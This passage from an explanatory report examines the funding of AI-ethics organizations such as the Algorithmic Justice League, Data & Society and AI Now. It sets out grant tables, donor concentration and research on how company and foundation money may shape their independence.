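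This gap matters because AJL's most influential research dates from these years or soon after. Buolamwini's two studies of commercial facial analysis, completed in 2018 and 2019, covered systems from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. By June 2020 all three companies had said they would stop or pause selling facial recognition to the police. The first study, at least, predates every known foundation grant to AJL, so foundations can't be credited with making it possible.

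### Ford's grants to AJL

Foundations mainly helped AJL publicize its findings. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* (2019) provided $212,000 from May 2019 for technical research and "creative science communication projects". That month Buolamwini testified before Congress and drew attention to tenants in Brooklyn whose landlord wanted to install facial recognition at their entrances. Six months later the landlord dropped the plan.

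Ford has supported AJL ever since. In 2020 it granted $121,330, the first part of $200,000 that it apparently split when AJL changed sponsors. In 2021 it granted $570,000 over five years, and in 2023 it granted $1,330,000 over three. With Ford's earlier grant, these come to $2,233,330, or $2,312,000 including the second part of the 2020 money.

Other foundations gave smaller amounts. The Heising-Simons Foundation (2023) awarded $400,000 in flexible support, and MacArthur gave $250,000 on similar terms that year.

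| Funder | Approved | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | June 2019 | $212,000 | Core support, May 2019 to April 2020 |
| Ford | April 2020 | $121,330 | Core support, May 2020 to April 2021 |
| Ford | August 2020 | $78,670 | Core support, through the new sponsor |
| Ford | May 2021 | $570,000 | Core support, April 2021 to March 2026 |
| Ford | August 2023 | $1,330,000 | Core support, July 2023 to June 2026 |
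| MacArthur | 2020 | $25,000 | Attendance at the *Coded Bias* premiere |
| MacArthur | 2023 | $250,000 | Flexible support for one year |
| Heising-Simons | 2023 | $400,000 | Flexible support |
| Mitchell Kapor Foundation | 2023 | Part of $983,000 | General operating expenses, for a fellowship program |
| Rockefeller | Not known | Not public | Project on reporting algorithmic harms |

The known amounts total $2,987,000, excluding the Kapor money, and Ford supplied more than three quarters of that. About two thirds of it dates from 2023. AJL therefore depends on one foundation more heavily than DAIR appears to. Its largest grant ended in June 2026. AJL has no published figure for reserves to compare with DAIR's, because it was still a project of Code for Science and Society in April 2026 and files no tax return of its own.

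Rockefeller's support shows how a foundation can shape a project without dictating it. Buolamwini met Camille François, a researcher on technology and human rights, at the foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. In the library there, they came up with the idea of adapting "bug bounties", rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws, to the harms that algorithms cause. Rockefeller then helped fund the resulting project, Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms.

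### AJL and company money

AJL does not appear to have a published rule on company money. It may refuse corporate gifts, as AI Now does, but its donor list could look the same if no company had offered one, or if a company had given money and neither side had announced it.

Buolamwini has worked with at least one company, Procter & Gamble. In 2021 she took part in a campaign about biased algorithms with its cosmetics brand Olay. Olay offers a tool that analyzes photographs of customers' skin, which is close to the technology AJL studies, so a gift from Olay could well count as company money. It is not clear whether Olay paid AJL, Buolamwini personally or neither. A personal fee would not appear in AJL's accounts, just as boyd's Microsoft salary did not appear in Data & Society's.

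## Does the source of the money affect independence?

No published study appears to have measured how company money affected the work of Data & Society or AI Now. Researchers have counted university professors' ties to companies, and a few have looked at whether those ties affect the topics professors choose. Researchers have studied foundation money less, but Data & Society's audited accounts and the large grants of 2026 give some idea of how much the organizations depend on a small group of funders.

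### Company ties among university researchers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the web pages and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It recorded whether any of fourteen large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had ever given each professor a grant or award, employed them, or funded their graduate study.

| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Had any financial tie |
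|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors whose funding was unknown, about a third of those who had written on AI ethics. Company money was common in the field, and professors who had written on AI ethics were no more likely to have received a company grant than AI researchers in general, so the figures aren't evidence that companies singled out their critics.

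The study counted ties from any point in a career and did not examine what the professors wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence research. They argue that people who need grants will drift toward questions that funders will pay for. They want to require financial independence of anyone who studies technology's effects on society, which is close to AI Now's present rule. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would count as tied under the study's definition.

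The paper names none of the four organizations. It does cite an article for the claim that large technology companies treat social problems as technical ones. That article was written by danah boyd, who was employed by Microsoft at the time, and two Data & Society researchers.

Later work comes closer to measuring an effect on which topics researchers study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20 percent of the articles disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Company ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the platforms' own dynamics.

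If companies preferred to blame users rather than products, their support would produce this pattern. But the study cannot show whether that support gave researchers these interests or went to people who already had them.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) sets out why even the second explanation would be a problem. A company can choose honest scientists whose interests and methods suit it, fund them and then leave them alone. The money helps them publish and win promotion, and their approach gains prestige. The paper calls this "industrial selection". This would be hard to catch with a gift acceptance policy, because the company attaches no conditions. Microsoft's gift to Data & Society could be an example, since the company employed boyd and knew her work before it funded her institute.

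The 2025 paper also gives an example of how statistical standards can change depending on the result. Meta's researchers used a lenient test when they reported that Facebook benefited people's well-being. A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside researchers used a stricter one. That study found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, but classed the result as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The correction is good practice, but the paper's complaint is that Meta did not apply it to its favorable findings.

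### Ochigame's and Whittaker's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions on their products. In this account, the companies could accept voluntary principles or mild laws that required tests for bias, but not bans. Paying academics to discuss ethics helped them by keeping attention away from bans.

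Most of the evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 it drafted a statement to California's courts on software that predicts which defendants are safe to release before trial. The draft set out requirements for using the software responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using it at all. After they objected, the Partnership added that many experts thought the software's score alone could never justify detention.

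Ochigame names both Data & Society and AI Now, but only in a list of organizations with industry money and leaders. Ochigame writes there that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded AI Now, so DeepMind's undated support must have begun before the end of 2019. Ochigame does not discuss anything that either organization published. AI Now's 2018 report does not fit the accusation well, because it made much of the same argument a year before Ochigame did. In it, Whittaker and colleagues wrote that communities should have the right to reject facial recognition, and that ethics codes do little without enforcement.

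Data & Society has a closer connection to the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft helped to found. Its donor list includes the Partnership in 2018, the year after Microsoft's last grant. The amount is not public.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, AI Now co-founder Whittaker (2021) argued that grants are only part of the problem, because modern AI research needs data and computing power that a few companies control. She compared these companies' influence with that of the US military over science during the Cold War. She also wrote that companies blunt criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often groups concerned with AI ethics (passage shared on a mailing list by Casilli, a professor in Paris).

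The article's abstract and the passages on the mailing list do not mention the four organizations. The charge is still awkward for AI Now, because companies had funded it too. Either those companies had misjudged AI Now, a strong critic, or they give money for more reasons than Whittaker acknowledges.

She also dismissed "AI bias bounties" as a remedy companies like because it treats discrimination as faulty code. AJL used Rockefeller Foundation money to develop a version of this idea that was meant to let communities report harms, so her criticism may not apply to it. But a group with foundation money can evidently still pursue ideas that companies also favor.

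### What the organizations published

AI Now's 2018 report, which criticized Google and Microsoft while they employed its founders, is still the best evidence against a strong effect of company money. The report's public summary, *Let’s begin with better regulation, protecting workers, and applying “truth in advertising”* (2018), also mentions Google's secret censored search engine for China. But the MacArthur Foundation describes AI Now's work that year as "supported by MacArthur", so foundation money may have paid for the report.

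Comparing the 2018 report with AI Now's later work is less reassuring. The report mentions a "highly concentrated AI sector" as one cause of the lack of accountability, yet none of its ten recommendations concerns competition law. In 2023, after the institute stopped taking company money, it called for enforcing competition law against the largest technology companies, according to InfluenceWatch.

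Company ties could have kept the subject off the earlier list, but there are other good explanations. By 2023 AI Now had new leaders, some of whom had advised the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Antitrust action against technology companies had also become much more common in Washington.

There is less evidence about Data & Society. Its best-known studies from the years when Microsoft gave it grants were about Uber drivers and online disinformation, and neither subject mainly concerns Microsoft. Data & Society may have been reluctant to study its donor, or it may have chosen Uber and disinformation simply because they were pressing subjects at the time.

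### Data & Society's dependence on three donors

In the year to May 2025, three donors supplied about 64 percent of Data & Society's revenue, or roughly $4.2 million, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Its audited accounts do not name the three, but nearly all the donors on its 2024 list are foundations. A single year's figure can exaggerate the concentration, since a multi-year grant such as the Knight Foundation's for 2024 to 2029 may have been counted largely as one year's income.

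Donors restricted $5.54 million of the $6.46 million in contributions that year, or 86 percent. Some of that money was restricted only in when the institute could spend it, so this does not show that foundations directed almost all of its work.

| Restricted to | Amount, May 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in later years | $2,469,750 | 39% |
| Research capacity | $1,933,521 | 30% |
| Fellowships and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative | $947,719 | 15% |
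| Trustworthy infrastructures, labor, health and climate | $1,056,268 | 16% |

Well over a third of the money was restricted only in time, and money for "research capacity" presumably leaves the institute a good deal of choice. Only about a sixth was tied to particular research subjects. But the institute spent $3.1 million during the year on purposes donors had specified, nearly half of all its expenses.

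The accounts give more reason to worry about whether the institute could survive losing a donor. Only $3.6 million of its $10 million in net assets was unrestricted, enough for six and a half months of spending. Two years earlier, it had $7.5 million in unrestricted assets. If one of the three large donors left, the institute would have limited time to find another.

### The grants of 2026

AI Now says that its funding is generally not earmarked, which allows for exceptions. In February 2026, the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million for the institute "to help scale the organization's work on national security and AI". MacArthur's earlier money, which helped open the institute in 2017, was general support. The word "scale" implies that AI Now was already doing this work, so MacArthur may have followed the institute's interests. But a grant of this size can still change the balance of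 an organization's work, because it pays for more staff on national security and not on, say, health care.

The grant was part of $10 million that MacArthur gave to support Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that plans to spend more than $500 million over five years. In the same round, MacArthur gave Data & Society $500,000 for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI.

On May 12, 2026, Humanity AI made the first grants from its pooled fund. AI Now and DAIR each received $500,000. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a program led by Data & Society that will begin with public meetings in libraries. That amount equals nearly half of the institute's revenue in the year to May 2025, though its partners may receive some of it. AJL was not among the first grantees. The Ford Foundation listed them when it announced a further $10 million open call for that summer.

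Eight of the ten founding members of Humanity AI, a pooled fund, had already funded at least one of the four organizations: Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel. This overlap may limit how much the fund reduces dependence, even though no single foundation decides who gets the money. An organization that lost the fund's confidence could have trouble with several of its other supporters at once.

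The funders also have aims. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, one of the ten members explains that the grants are for groups that are "actively shifting the balance of power", not for "thought pieces". This suits AI Now, which already works to change policy. A researcher who concluded that the present balance was acceptable would probably find it harder to get funding from the same donors. Foundations, like companies, can choose researchers whose views they like and then have little need to interfere.

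The four organizations study technology companies, not foundations, so a foundation usually has less to lose from a particular finding than a technology company does. It is more likely to influence which subjects get attention than what researchers conclude about a product.

### Technology fortunes behind the foundations

That difference shrinks when a foundation's wealth came from technology.

| Source of the fortune | Donor | Organizations funded |
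|---|---|---|
| eBay (Pierre Omidyar) | Omidyar Network, Luminate | Data & Society, AI Now |
| Microsoft (Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates) | Gates Foundation, Pivotal Ventures | Data & Society; AI Now (Pivotal only) |
| Hewlett-Packard | Hewlett and Packard foundations | Data & Society |
| Craigslist (Craig Newmark) | Craig Newmark Philanthropies | Data & Society |
| Lotus, a software company (Mitchell Kapor) | Kapor Center and foundation | DAIR, AJL |

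Data & Society still had links to Microsoft wealth after it separated from Microsoft. Its donor list for 2018 and 2019 includes Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's company.

A funder's current business interests matter more to independence than where an old fortune came from. Ford's money came from cars and Rockefeller's from oil, but few people would expect either foundation to defend those industries today. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which supported Data & Society and AI Now in 2017, is a harder case. Most of its money came from Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, according to The Intercept. This counts as foundation money under the definitions used for grants, but Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and so had a legal duty to the company's shareholders.

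The Intercept has a similar tie. Omidyar funds the publication, as Ochigame's article disclosed.

### Personal ties

A personal tie such as boyd's job at Microsoft is easy to miss in a study of grants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that collaboration was a more common company tie in social media research than funding. They also found that 11 percent of the papers handled by journal editors with company ties were by those editors' recent co-authors, and they found no such case among the other editors.

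John Palfrey is the clearest example of a personal tie on the foundation side. He was on Data & Society's board in 2015 and became president of the MacArthur Foundation in September 2019. MacArthur had already made grants to the institute in 2014, 2016 and 2018, so Palfrey's presidency cannot explain how the relationship began. The foundation has continued to support Data & Society under him, including with the $500,000 grant in 2026. MacArthur's announcement of that grant quotes him but does not mention that he had been on Data & Society's board.

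The grants would very likely have continued under another president, given their history. The president's tie to Data & Society may still have helped it, because a foundation president who knows an applicant's work from the inside needs less persuading. Smaller organizations without such contacts have to explain their work from the beginning.

Joichi Ito had more connections than Palfrey. As director of the MIT Media Lab, he financed projects through the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. He also sat on the boards of MacArthur and Knight, both of which funded Data & Society, until he resigned in 2019 over his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. The Intercept reported that he was in frequent contact with the people running Data & Society and AI Now. None of this shows that he arranged a grant for either organization, but it shows that an organization in this field needed to know only a few people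 to reach funders.

### Omidyar and the Federal Trade Commission

Conservative critics see a political version of the same problem. *Civil Beat Publisher Monopolizes Federal Trade Commission* (Rosiak, 2024), which first appeared in the Daily Wire under another title, linked Omidyar's giving to his network's 2020 call to "reimagine capitalism". According to InfluenceWatch's summary of the charge, organizations with Omidyar money, including AI Now, used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies.

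In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission appointed Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, all of AI Now, to advise it on AI. They worked in an informal group that had disbanded by April 2023.

Omidyar's part in this is much less certain. The Omidyar Network and Luminate were donors to AI Now in June 2024, two and a half years after the appointments. The only well-documented Omidyar money from before the appointments is his share of the 2017 pooled fund, while Ford and MacArthur had given AI Now $2 million directly. Whittaker's own post was a Minderoo professorship at New York University, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, and Minderoo is a different foundation.

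Neither AI Now nor Omidyar appears to have answered the article publicly. On its website, AI Now says the commission invited its leaders and calls the invitation an honor that recognized their work. This is plausible, since the commission's chair, Lina Khan, wanted stricter regulation and AI Now's leaders were well-known critics of the industry. But donors' support may have helped make them well known.

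Critics of company money have used the same kind of evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a professor who did research with indirect Google funding, opposed antitrust scrutiny of the company, and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which later dropped its case against Google. If that sequence suggests Google's influence, the Omidyar charge deserves to be taken seriously too, although in both cases the agency may simply have hired people who already agreed with it.
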